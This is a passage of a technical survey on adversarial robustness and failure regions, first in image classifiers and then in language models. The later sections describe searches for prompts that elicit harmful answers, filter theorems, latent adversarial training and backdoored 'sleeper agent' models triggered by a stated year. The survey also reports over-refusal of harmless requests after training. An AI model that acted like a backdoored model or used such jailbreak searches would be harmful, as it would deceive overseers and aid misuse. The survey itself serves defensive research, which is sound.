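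These accuracy figures are all upper bounds on robustness, because attacks can miss failures. Four published defences in RobustBench's 2020 ranking kept only between 0.00% and 1.35% accuracy under AutoAttack. Results can vary widely between attacks on the same network. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares attacks that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. On one CIFAR-10 network, some of these attacks left accuracy at about 75% and others at about 35%. Even strong attacks miss different failures. Across the CIFAR-10 tests, the GRS attack succeeded on 455 images where the sAA attack failed, and the reverse happened on 263.

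Defenders can reply that the best attacks now give largely similar results. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran a large pool of attacks that each look for the smallest change that fools a network. They then scored individual attacks and combinations of attacks by how close their results came to the smallest changes found by any attack in the pool. On 13 networks, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% for ℓ∞, where 100% would mean that no attack in the pool did better. For ℓ2, its lowest score was 93.7%.

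This is good evidence that a slightly different attack would not change the ℓ∞ figures much. But the score only compares attacks with each other, and all the attacks in the pool follow gradients, so they may all miss the same failures.

A robustness certificate covers every point in the ball, so it rules out even failure regions too small for any search to find. But each certificate applies only to one ball around one image. Because the test images are a random sample, the share of them with a certificate is an estimate of the share among new images from the same source. With 10,000 test images, the margin of error is at most about one percentage point. The certificates provide no guarantee for images from another source or for larger perturbations.

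### Larger and smaller radii

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained networks at several ℓ∞ radii and attacked each of them at all of these radii with 20-step PGD. These are the accuracies of their ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10:

| Training radius | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
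| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| All five, with ε as an input | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |

Each row also shows how far the failures are from the images. The network trained at 1/255 loses 6 points of accuracy within its training radius, another 10 between 1/255 and 2/255, and then about 13 per brightness step up to 4/255. Many of its failures therefore lie just outside its training radius. The network trained at 8/255 loses only 4 to 6 points per step over the whole range, but it is 9 points less accurate on unaltered images.

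Comparing defences at a single radius can also be misleading. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 networks, and 17 of them moved by at least five places in the ranking when the ℓ2 radius changed. The problem is smaller for ℓ∞, where they found only one pair of networks, on ImageNet, that changed order beyond the standard radius. They suggest ranking networks by the area under the curve of accuracy against radius.

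Hou and Liu's own solution is the last row of the table, a single network that receives ε as an extra input. A small added module rescales and shifts the network's internal features F(x) by amounts that depend on ε:

$$(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon))\odot F(x) + B(\varepsilon)$$

Here ⊙ multiplies each feature by its own factor. The module adds only 4.6% more parameters, and on CIFAR-10 the network does about as well at each radius as the best of the five specialised networks.

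However, each value of ε gives a different classifier with its own failure set. The 93.9% on unaltered images and the 45.2% at 8/255 come from different values of ε, and whoever runs the network has to choose one without knowing how strong an attack will be. The method also worked less well on Tiny ImageNet, where a WideResNet's accuracy at 8/255 was 21.8%, compared with 39.6% for a network trained only at that radius.

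### Other norms and other data

A guarantee in one norm implies a guarantee in another, but usually a much weaker one. No single value can change by more than the ℓ1 or ℓ2 length of the whole change, so a network that resists all ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255 (about 0.031) also resists all ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes up to that size. The usual test radii for CIFAR-10 are 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, which are about 16 and 380 times larger.

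Attacks on a few pixels show how vulnerable a network can remain outside the perturbation ball it was trained on. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests a WideResNet trained against ℓ2 changes to CIFAR-10 images. Several attacks that could change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels reduced its accuracy to between 6% and 13%. These changes are far outside the network's threat model, since 20 pixels have 60 colour values, and changing each by its full range gives an ℓ2 length of 7.7.

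In practice, robustness extends well beyond what the inequalities guarantee. Wang and colleagues trained their largest network only against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, or about 0.016. The network still classified 70.4% of images correctly under ℓ2 attacks with a radius of 2, and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks with a radius of 75. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* also finds that using convolutional layers instead of the layer that cuts an image into patches improves accuracy under unseen ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

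Part of the reason may be that different threat models share many failures. Within the same ℓ1 budget, an attacker can make large changes to a few values or small changes to many. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) fixed the budget and looked for the tightest limit on the change to any one value at which an attack kept at least 95% of its success.

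In all 18 tested combinations of an attack, a dataset and an ordinarily trained network, a limit of 32/255 or less on the change to each value was enough. In one CIFAR-100 test, the limit was 2/255 and the total budget was 4, so an attack that used the whole budget had to change at least 510 of the image's 3,072 values. The attack has to stay within the limit during its search, because clipping a finished change to the limit instead reduced the success rate by up to 88 percentage points.

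In 8 of the 18 cases, the limit was no larger than the usual ℓ∞ radius for that dataset. In those cases, attacks found nearly as many failures in the overlap of the two balls as in the whole ℓ1 ball. ℓ∞ training targets this overlap, so it should also remove many of the failures that ℓ1 attacks find. The limits varied more for adversarially trained networks, possibly because ℓ∞ training had already removed failures from the overlap, so attacks needed larger changes to fewer input values.

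Defenders can also train against several norms at once. That widens the protected region, but Hou and Liu note that the objectives conflict, so a network usually loses some accuracy against each kind of attack.

The images can also change. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust models on shifted data and on unfamiliar kinds of attack. Robustness fell substantially, but the models that were most robust on the original data also tended to be the most robust after a shift. Standard robust accuracy is therefore useful for comparing networks under new conditions, but it overestimates their robustness there.

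### The space between training images

Adversarial training searches the balls around training images, but new images lie between them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argued in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) that these balls cover very little of the space where a network needs to be right. They assumed the images of each class lie on a thin sheet, or *manifold*, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. To resist every change of size up to ε to every possible image, a network must be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the sheet.

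In the simplest case, the data fill a straight line segment, with a training point every 2ε. No point on the segment is more than ε from a training point, so the balls cover all the data. In the plane, the tube is a strip of width 2ε. Each square of the strip contains one disc, which covers π/4, or 78.5%, of it. In three dimensions the tube is a cylinder, and the balls cover two thirds of it. If V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the share is

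$$\frac{V_d}{2V_{d-1}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{d}}$$

In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, this is only 2.3%. The balls around two training points touch at a single point, halfway along the segment between them. A failure directly to the side of that point can be as close to the data as we like without lying in any training ball.

The coverage shrinks much faster if the sheet has more dimensions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that for a sheet M of dimension k and a set X of training points, the share of the tube that the balls cover is at most of order

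$$\left(\frac{2\pi}{d-k}\right)^{k/2}\frac{\varepsilon^{k}\,|X|}{\mathrm{vol}_k(M)}$$

where |X| is the number of training points and vol_k(M) is the size of the sheet. For a flat ten-dimensional sheet in 3,072 dimensions, with training points on a grid 2ε apart, the share is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

A simple classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training point needs fewer examples. Suppose two classes lie on parallel flat sheets 2 apart, and we want correct answers up to 0.9 from each sheet. The largest balls that cannot overlap with those of the other class have a radius of 1. Take an input at height 0.9 above its sheet whose nearest training point is a distance δ away along the sheet. It lies inside that point's ball if

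$$\delta^2 + 0.9^2 \le 1^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \le 0.44$$

The nearest-neighbour classifier only needs the input to be closer to its own training point than to the other sheet, which is 1.1 away:

$$\delta^2 + 0.9^2 < 1.1^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta < 0.63$$

Its training points can therefore be 1.45 times as far apart in every direction along the sheet, so about one-fortieth as many points are enough to cover a ten-dimensional sheet.

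Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used this idea to change adversarial training. The *Voronoi cell* of a training image contains all inputs that are closer to that image than to any other training image. Their attack starts at an image and takes steps that increase the loss, stopping when the next step would land closer to an image of another class than to the starting image. It ignores other images of the same class, since crossing into their cells does no harm. The method needs no fixed ε, because the search goes further where the other classes are further away.

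They compared the two methods on points from two parallel planes, retraining a small network 20 times. The training points formed a grid, and each test point was at the center of a grid square, at a distance of exactly 1 from the nearest training points. The coverage figures here follow from the volumes of the balls and ignore the edges of the planes. The accuracies are averages over a range of attack sizes.

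| Dimensions of the space | Share of the tube in balls of radius 1 | Accuracy, training on balls | Accuracy, training on Voronoi cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | at most 26% | 94% | 99% |
| 502 | at most 0.6% | 87% | 92% |

The Voronoi method did better, but the results also support the defenders of ordinary adversarial training. The balls covered less than a fortieth as much of the tube in 502 dimensions as in 12, yet accuracy fell by only 7 points, so these networks evidently labeled points correctly well beyond the balls. This is consistent with the coverage theorem, which limits what training on balls can guarantee but not what a network learns.

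On MNIST, the Voronoi network and that of Mądry and colleagues were nearly equal in accuracy up to a radius of 0.3, the radius Mądry and colleagues had trained theirs for. At 0.4, the Voronoi network was still 76.3% accurate and the other only 2.6%. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, both networks had an average accuracy of 29%, but the Voronoi network was less accurate on unaltered images and more robust to larger changes.

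The 76.3% figure is an upper bound based on only two attacks, FGSM and an iterative version of it. Much longer searches have found many more failures in other MNIST defences. A change of 0.4 is also large enough to alter the digit itself.

### When the correct label changes inside the ball

If the correct label changes somewhere inside a certified ball, the certificate guarantees a mistake.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found such mistakes on MNIST in a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. They looked for changes within that radius that would make people see a different digit, rather than changes that would alter the network's answer. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.4 is enough to add a faint stroke or fade an existing one. People agreed with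 the network's label on only 60% of the altered digits.

At most 13% of the digits lacked a certificate. If the altered digits were typical of the test set, the network provably kept its label on at least 27% of them while people changed theirs. The network was under-sensitive, as in the goose and terrier experiments, but these failures were inside the certified balls.

These failures can belong to a larger region rather than being isolated pockets. Suppose the network classifies every image in a ball around a 3 as "3", but people read some of those images as 8s. The failures begin where the correct label changes, not at the network's decision boundary. This region may continue outside the ball for as long as the network outputs "3" and people see an 8. Training with a larger radius would push the decision boundary further away and could make the region larger.

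The simplest solution is to use a smaller radius, and 8/255 works well for photographs. But shrinking the radius conflicts with the usual defense against attacks from outside the ball, which is to train on larger changes. No single radius suits all images if some are much closer to another class than others.

Voronoi cells partly adapt to this, since they stop halfway between training images of different classes. But the halfway point in pixel distance may not be where people start to see another digit. A few faint strokes can turn an image into a different digit while leaving it closer to the original than to any other training image.

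Another option is to replace pixel distance with a measure closer to human perception. LPIPS, a common choice, compares how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) used distances of this kind to define a threat model for adversarial training. This threat model can allow a large shift in brightness while excluding a small stroke that changes a digit, but only if the measure matches human judgement. Shirian and colleagues used LPIPS to compare altered images and cautioned that a lower score does not prove that people would miss the change. A certificate for an LPIPS ball could therefore cover images whose correct label has changed.

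### Rotation, darkness and saturation

Some ordinary changes to an image fall outside all the usual perturbation balls. Darkening a photograph by a tenth lowers a colour value of 200 to 180, which is five times the change that an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 allows. Rotating it by a few degrees can change values near edges even more. People still recognise the picture, so a model that misclassifies it has clearly failed.

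*Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024) mapped the failures of three ImageNet classifiers when images were changed in rotation, darkness and saturation. Five levels of each change gave 125 combinations. A learning program tried these combinations on different images and received a reward when the classifier made a mistake, and a larger one for more confident mistakes. It learned which combinations were most likely to cause failures.

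The program found many more failures than simpler searches. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, it found 499, while five other methods found between 33 and 44. On EfficientNet, the most accurate of the three networks, it found 109, while the other methods found between 11 and 22.

Sagar and colleagues call the result a *failure landscape*. Each point is a transformation, and its colour shows how strongly the program favours that transformation for causing mistakes, averaged over its visits. A landscape therefore combines many images and is not a slice through the failure set around any one of them. A bright patch shows that similar transformations often cause mistakes, but the mistakes on different images may belong to unrelated failure regions.

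They also compared landscapes before and after FGSM training. After training, the network was more robust to transformations near the unaltered image but still failed on more distant ones, including a combination of three steps of rotation with four steps each of darkness and saturation. Some transformations appeared more likely to cause failures after training than before.

This fits the objective of adversarial training, which has no term for failures outside the balls. But the evidence comes from visual comparisons of a few landscapes, and the failure rate for each transformation wasn't measured. FGSM training is also a weak form of adversarial training that can lead to catastrophic overfitting, so the result may not hold for multi-step training. Stronger evidence comes from Ford and colleagues' noise and weather tests, in which adversarial training helped against some large changes and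 hurt against others.

A natural response is to include the transformations in training. Sagar and colleagues retrained the last layer of each classifier on the transformation that caused the most trouble. The program then found fewer failures and shifted to other combinations of transformations. They suggest repeating the process until the remaining failures occur only under conditions that are unlikely in use. A surveillance system for a tropical city, for example, does not have to work in snow. This can make a network safer for a particular purpose, but the method tests only the transformations that someone chose beforehand.

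### Rare failures

All of these threat models treat an image as vulnerable if even one allowed change causes a misclassification. A network is *probabilistically robust* on an image if it misclassifies the image under no more than a chosen share ρ of randomly drawn changes. In 2022, Robey, Chamon and colleagues proposed a training method for this that aims for a compromise between average and worst-case accuracy.

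The requirement is much easier to check than worst-case robustness. If a network makes no mistakes on 1,000 random changes to an image, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.3% of all such changes. The check doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't affect the result.

For changes to individual pixels, however, the tolerance permits failures very close to the image. Suppose we draw changes uniformly from an ℓ2 ball in 3,072 dimensions, and a flat boundary separates failures from correct answers. A random change typically moves the image towards or away from the boundary by only about 1/55 of the radius. Failures make up 1% of the ball when the boundary is 2.33 times that distance from the image, or about 4% of the radius. A network could therefore be probabilistically robust with ρ = 1% even though an attacker needs only about 1/24 of the permitted change to cause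 a failure.

When an input can change in only a few ways, rare failures are less likely to be close to the original. If a flat boundary lies halfway from the centre of a three-dimensional ball to its edge, 16% of the ball is beyond it. In 3,072 dimensions the share is less than 10⁻¹⁹⁰, so random sampling would almost never find those failures. Probabilistic robustness is therefore most useful for changes such as rotation and lighting, which have few parameters and often happen by chance. The landscapes of Sagar and colleagues have only 125 combinations of changes, so we can test every one on each image and count the separate groups of failures directly.

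## Failure regions in language models

The definition of a failure region has to change for language models because their inputs are text. A prompt is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. There are no intermediate values between tokens, so no continuous path joins two different prompts. The definition that works for images would therefore make every failing prompt a separate failure region.

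To define a region of prompts, we have to decide which prompts are neighbours. We could choose prompts that differ in a single token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt then has about two million neighbours, so chains of neighbouring prompts that all fail may be easy to find. But swapping "with" for "without" can reverse what a prompt asks for, so the prompts in a chain may have quite different correct answers.

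We could also give each prompt a position and count two prompts as neighbours if their positions are close enough. The position could be an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a network computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. It could also be a *descriptor*, a shorter list of scores for a few chosen properties. Suppose three failing prompts score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for formality, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for length. If neighbours can be at most 0.15 apart, the failures form one region by formality and three by length. If the limit is 0.45, they form one region by either measure.

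### A map of two prompt properties

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) maps failures by how indirectly a prompt makes its request and how much authority it claims. A language model scores both properties from 0 to 1, and the resulting square is divided into 625 cells (25 × 25). For each model tested, a search made 15,000 queries and kept the prompt in each cell that produced the most harmful answer. Two other models rated the answers in ten categories of harm, and the highest rating became the cell's score. A cell counts as a failure if its score is above 0.5.

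| Model | Filled cells | Failing cells | Share of filled cells that fail | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% | 0.47 |

Munshi and colleagues describe Llama-3-8B's failures as a single massive region, and GPT-OSS-20B's as a fragmented mosaic in which failing and safe cells lie side by side. Taken literally, these descriptions would give Llama-3-8B one extended failure region and GPT-OSS-20B many isolated ones.

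### What a failing cell represents

Each cell records only the worst answer the search found there, so a map can look solid whether nearly all prompts fail or only a few do. For Llama-3-8B, 15,000 queries over 394 cells averages 38 per cell. If every query had an independent 7% chance of failing, a cell with 38 queries would have a 1 − 0.93³⁸, or about 94%, chance of containing at least one failure. The search was not random, so 7% is not an estimate of the model's failure rate.

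A safe cell is even weaker evidence, because one more query could turn it into a failing cell. On GPT-OSS-20B, Munshi and colleagues also ran three other search methods with the same number of queries. These filled 160, 395 and 217 cells, of which 42.5%, 18.5% and 0% failed. The 64.3% in the table therefore depends heavily on the search method. Results can also vary between runs of the same method. In tests of five further models with 3,000 queries per run, the number of failing cells averaged 85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a standard deviation of 1 over three runs, and 146 for Mistral Large 3, with a standard deviation of 77.

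The figures are also counts of failing cells, not of connected groups. If GPT-OSS-20B's 146 failing cells were scattered at random over the grid, about 50 would share no side with another failing cell. A map can therefore look fragmented by chance, though Munshi and colleagues report that the failing cells in this map are concentrated in certain areas.

Neighbouring cells may hold very different prompts. The worst prompt in one cell may be about fraud and the worst in the next about violence, with nothing in common except two similar scores. An unbroken patch of failing cells therefore does not show that there is a continuous path of failing prompts. Finding such a path would require changing one prompt into the other in small steps and checking the model's answer at each step.

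The map is closer to a projection than to a cross-section, which can make one region look like several. Separate regions can overlap in a projection and appear as one. If small changes to a prompt caused only small changes in its two scores, separate patches in a complete projection would have to come from separate regions. But 398 of GPT-OSS-20B's 625 cells are empty, so the gaps between its patches may only be cells that the search failed to fill.

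GPT-5-Mini's result is the firmest of the three, since 15,000 queries produced no score above 0.5. But the highest score was exactly 0.50, so the result still depends on the threshold. The scoring gives equal weight to the judges' votes and their confidence, so a maximum of 0.50 could mean only that no judge ever voted "unsafe". *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on the same model, in which 7 of 14 filled cells were above a threshold of 0.30.

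These results do not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the models come from different developers and differ in many ways, and Munshi and colleagues did not retrain any of them.

### A minimum size for islands

Bhatt and colleagues proved a limit on how small a failure region can be. Let f be the harm score, τ the threshold, and L the most that the score can change per unit of distance. If a prompt p fails, the score must travel at least (f(p) − τ)/L in any direction before it falls to the threshold. The connected component that contains p therefore satisfies

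$$\text{diameter} \ge \frac{2\,(f(p)-\tau)}{L}$$

For Llama-3-8B, Munshi and colleagues estimated L at 6.75. A failure with the maximum score of 1 would then belong to a region at least 0.148 wide, or nearly four cells. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Bhatt and colleagues estimated L at 23.63, which lowers the minimum width to about one cell. Both estimates come from the scores of filled cells. The score may change more steeply between other prompts, so the true minimum could be smaller.

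Bhatt and colleagues predict that adversarial training fragments failure regions, but they cite two other papers for this and do not test it. Their theorem sets only a minimum size for failure regions, so a steeper score allows smaller regions but does not create them. The prediction also assumes that adversarial training makes the score steeper. Lunk and colleagues found smaller gradients in image classifiers after training at larger radii. A similar effect in language models would raise the minimum size.

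### Can a filter remove a failure region?

An input filter rewrites or blocks prompts before they reach the model. Bhatt and colleagues proved that if the space of prompts is connected, no continuous filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged can make every prompt safe. Because the filter is continuous, it must also leave prompts at the edge of the safe region unchanged, so some prompt whose score is exactly the threshold τ reaches the model as written. This may be harmless, since the model's answer to that prompt could be a polite refusal.

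They also proved a stronger result about clear failures near z. Let K be the largest factor by which the filter can stretch the distance between two prompts. A prompt x at distance r from z ends up at most Kr from z, so the filter moves it by at most (K + 1)r. If the score changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance along these moves, then

$$f(D(x)) \ge f(x) - \ell\,(K+1)\,r$$

where D(x) is the filtered prompt. Any x whose score exceeds the threshold by more than ℓ(K + 1)r still fails.

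Munshi and colleagues turn this into the condition G > ℓ(K + 1), where G is the smallest amount by which the failures in a region exceed the threshold. This leaves out the distance r, which does no harm for distances up to 1. They tested three filters on Llama-3-8B, with G estimated at 0.375. The smallest value of K was 13.14, so the condition requires

$$\ell < \frac{0.375}{14.14} \approx 0.027$$

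They give no value for ℓ. Its upper limit, L, is 6.75, about 250 times what the condition allows. A filter that brings even one failing cell below the threshold must also have an ℓ that is much too large, because it lowers the score by at least 0.375 over a distance of at most 1.41, the map's diagonal. Its ℓ is therefore at least 0.27.

Bhatt and colleagues use a different G, the steepness of the score at the edge of the safe region. They estimate it at about 5 for Llama-3-8B. The condition holds, since 5 > 2, with an assumed ℓ of 1 and a hypothetical filter that has K = 1. With the values of K that Munshi and colleagues measured, the right-hand side would be at least 14, so the condition would fail.

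Munshi and colleagues report that their measurements never violated a related bound, f(D(x)) ≥ τ − LK·dist(x, Z), where Z is the set of safe prompts. But LK is at least 89, so for a failing prompt one cell width (0.04) from the nearest safe one, the bound is 0.5 − 3.5, or about −3. Scores cannot be negative, so no measurement at that distance could have violated the bound.

The maps themselves say more about the filters:

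| Filter on Llama-3-8B | Filled cells | Failing cells | Share of filled cells that fail | Originally failing cells that still fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 394 | 370 | 93.9% | – |
| Blocks unusual text | 329 | 310 | 94.2% | 76.5% |
| Paraphrases | 318 | 283 | 89.0% | 70.0% |
| Rewrites by written principles | 117 | 107 | 91.5% | 27.3% |

The share of filled cells that fail is nearly constant. This is weak support for the claim that filters cannot remove failure regions, because a cell that becomes empty drops out of both the failing cells and the total. The third filter reduced the number of failing cells by 71%, but the share fell by only 2.4 points.

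Some cells may be empty because the search didn't reach them, and others because they are safe. Filling an empty cell requires a score of at least 0.05, so a cell with only harmless answers may stay empty. The persistence of 27.3% is therefore a better measure of what remained after the third filter, though some of the missing cells might fail after a longer search.

Bhatt and colleagues also simulated simple discontinuous filters on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo by moving failing cells a limited number of grid steps towards safe ones. With one step, 55 of 66 failing cells still failed, and with eight steps none did. For a smooth filter that moved prompts almost parallel to the edge of the safe region, the theorem predicted that three cells would keep failing, and all three did, along with 65 others.

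Unlike retraining, a filter does not change the model's own failure set. Bhatt and colleagues state that their theorems do not rule out safety through training.

### Clusters of wrong answers

A failure can also be a wrong answer rather than a harmful one. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searches for questions that have checkable answers and that a model answers incorrectly. It alternates between new topics and small variations on questions it has already tried. It then computes an embedding for each failure from the question and a description of the error. A clustering algorithm groups failures whose embeddings are close together and marks the rest as noise.

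| Model | Clusters from existing benchmarks | Average size | Clusters from the search | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 60.3 | 19 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30.3 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114.0 | 11 | 13.6 |
| Ministral-14B | 6 | 25.0 | 18 | 10.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B has about 240 clustered failures from each source, but they form 4 clusters for one source and 19 for the other. Since the model is the same, the difference comes from the questions.

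These clusters are not connected components. The algorithm looks for dense groups among known failures, and a gap between two groups may contain failures that nobody has generated. A search that tries many variations on a known failure also creates a dense group around it. Because the embedding includes a description of the error, two nearly identical questions can be far apart if the model got them wrong in different ways.

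In tests on five models, between 32% and 51% of failures were classed as noise because they belonged to no cluster, but any of them might have failing neighbours that the search missed. To describe each cluster, Huang and colleagues pair failures at its edge with the nearest questions that the model answered correctly. This gives some evidence of where a group of failures stops, although they caution that it is not a formal decision boundary.

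Across successive GPT and Mistral models, failures became less spread out and formed fewer, tighter clusters. Many things change between model generations, so this change in shape can't be credited to any one kind of training. Huang and colleagues also trained two models on the failures they had found. Accuracy on similar questions improved, though the gains levelled off after 150 to 200 examples, and accuracy on general benchmarks stayed about the same.

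### Adversarial training on embeddings and activations

In adversarial training for image models, the attack changes each colour value slightly along the gradient. Tokens are discrete and can't be changed this way, so many methods perturb the embedding vectors that represent them inside the model. *Latent adversarial training* instead perturbs the activations of a later layer. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) keeps the min-max objective of ordinary adversarial training but changes the loss to L(g(f(x) + δ), y), where f is the layers before the perturbation δ and g is the layers after it.

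The perturbation ball is now in activation space. As Casper and colleagues note, real inputs cannot produce every possible activation, so some of the failures that the attack finds cannot be caused by any prompt. One reason to attack activations is that this may trigger a harmful behaviour without anyone having to find the text that would cause it. But the ball's radius does not correspond to a fixed amount of change in the text, so robustness inside the ball does not guarantee correct answers to any particular set of prompts.

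*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) found that latent training also changed Llama 2 7B's internal representations, concentrating the difference between harmful and harmless requests in two directions. This finding does not show how the failing prompts are arranged.

### Implanted failures

Researchers can create a failure region on purpose by planting a backdoor, then test whether training removes it. They know in advance that the model should fail on inputs that contain the trigger.

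*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison et al., 2024) implanted a backdoor that made a model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. It found that adversarial training could even strengthen the backdoor, according to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024). A stronger backdoor could mean that the model fails more reliably when the trigger is present. It could also mean that the failure region shrinks to fit the trigger more exactly, which would leave the region in place but make it harder to find, because fewer similar prompts would reveal it.

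Casper and colleagues found that backdoors became more entrenched in some of their tests on Llama-2-7B. This happened with ordinary adversarial training on embeddings, with latent adversarial training and with random perturbations, so it did not require an adversarial search. They used two training datasets and the same eight triggers. Latent adversarial training removed the backdoors better on one dataset, and ordinary adversarial training did better on the other.

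Sheshadri and colleagues obtained much better results with a targeted version, in which the attack on the activations is designed to elicit a specific harmful behaviour. They tested it on five backdoored models, using a score that is higher for safer answers. With the trigger present, one model's score rose from −12.9 to −8.7 when they trained it only to prefer harmless answers, and to 2.7 when they added latent attacks. The same model scored 4.3 without the trigger, so the trigger still made its answers less safe.

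They also trained the models on approximate triggers that another team had reconstructed. Four of the five models trained without latent attacks still had negative scores when given the real trigger, while all five trained with latent attacks had positive scores. Training on prompts that resemble a trigger therefore does not guarantee that a model will stop failing on the trigger itself.

### Kinds of input outside the training set

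Developers rarely know where the remaining failures are, so they need adversarial training to work on kinds of input it did not include. The evidence from images is mixed. Casper and colleagues trained an ImageNet network against small pixel changes and tested it on 18 other kinds of attack. At most of the points they checked during training, the network was less robust to these attacks than before, though latent adversarial training did better.

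The first results in language models looked more encouraging. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with perturbed embeddings and activations, then tested it on six kinds of prompt. Before training, the model gave harmful answers 48.8% of the time on the worst of the six. Refusal training without perturbations reduced the worst figure to 14.3%, and adding the perturbations reduced it to 6.8%.

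A seventh kind of prompt, generated by a separate language model, would have changed this picture. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested several trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests, using these prompts and four kinds of input similar to those in earlier tests. The generated prompts are closer to natural text than most optimised attacks. The table gives the share of requests for which the model produced a harmful answer.

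| Training | Worst of the four other kinds | Generated prompts | At least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 13% | 88% | 88% |
| Perturbed activations | 15% | 94% | 94% |
| Perturbed embeddings and altered text | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Generated prompts with perturbed embeddings | 8% | 32% | 36% |

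Perturbing embeddings or activations during training removed most failures of four kinds but left most of the fifth kind, failures on generated prompts. Training on generated prompts alone removed most failures on those prompts but left the model vulnerable to one of the other kinds. Results were similar on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, where two existing forms of adversarial training left failure rates of 92% and 75% on the generated prompts.

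Hu and colleagues proposed the combination in the last row, which did best overall. Its result on generated prompts comes from training on prompts of that kind. The gain carried over to new requests, since the test used a different set of harmful requests, but these results do not show that the method would work on a sixth kind of input.

The researchers attribute these failures to training prompts that cover too little of natural language, even though adversarial training searches thoroughly around each one. Gaps between training images cause the same problem. When the researchers increased the number of generated prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16, the failure rate on such prompts fell from 54% to 22%. The choice of prompts also mattered. A model trained on 16 prompts per behaviour that rarely caused failures in the original model resisted 39% of attacks using such prompts, compared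 with 46% for a model trained on a single prompt that often caused them.

These tests do not show whether the remaining failures are islands. Failures on one kind of input could form many regions, or they could belong to a single region that also includes failures on other kinds. Hu and colleagues also limited the number of search steps but not the size of the perturbations to the embeddings, so there is no radius within which we would expect failures to be gone.

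The training also reduced failures on harmful requests while adding failures on harmless ones. Harmless requests that the model refuses belong to the failure set, even though attack tests don't include them. The original Llama-3-8B complied with 66% of the requests in a test of excessive caution. It complied with only 44% to 46% after the various forms of adversarial training that perturb embeddings or activations.

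Another recent defence generalises better, on average, to new kinds of attack. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between tokens. When its training included only plain harmful requests, the model rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% when the training included three kinds of attack. But a model with a good average can still fail often on one kind of input. In Hu and colleagues' test, the model trained with perturbed embeddings gave harmful answers to 21% of requests on average across the five kinds of input, but to 88% of requests of one kind.
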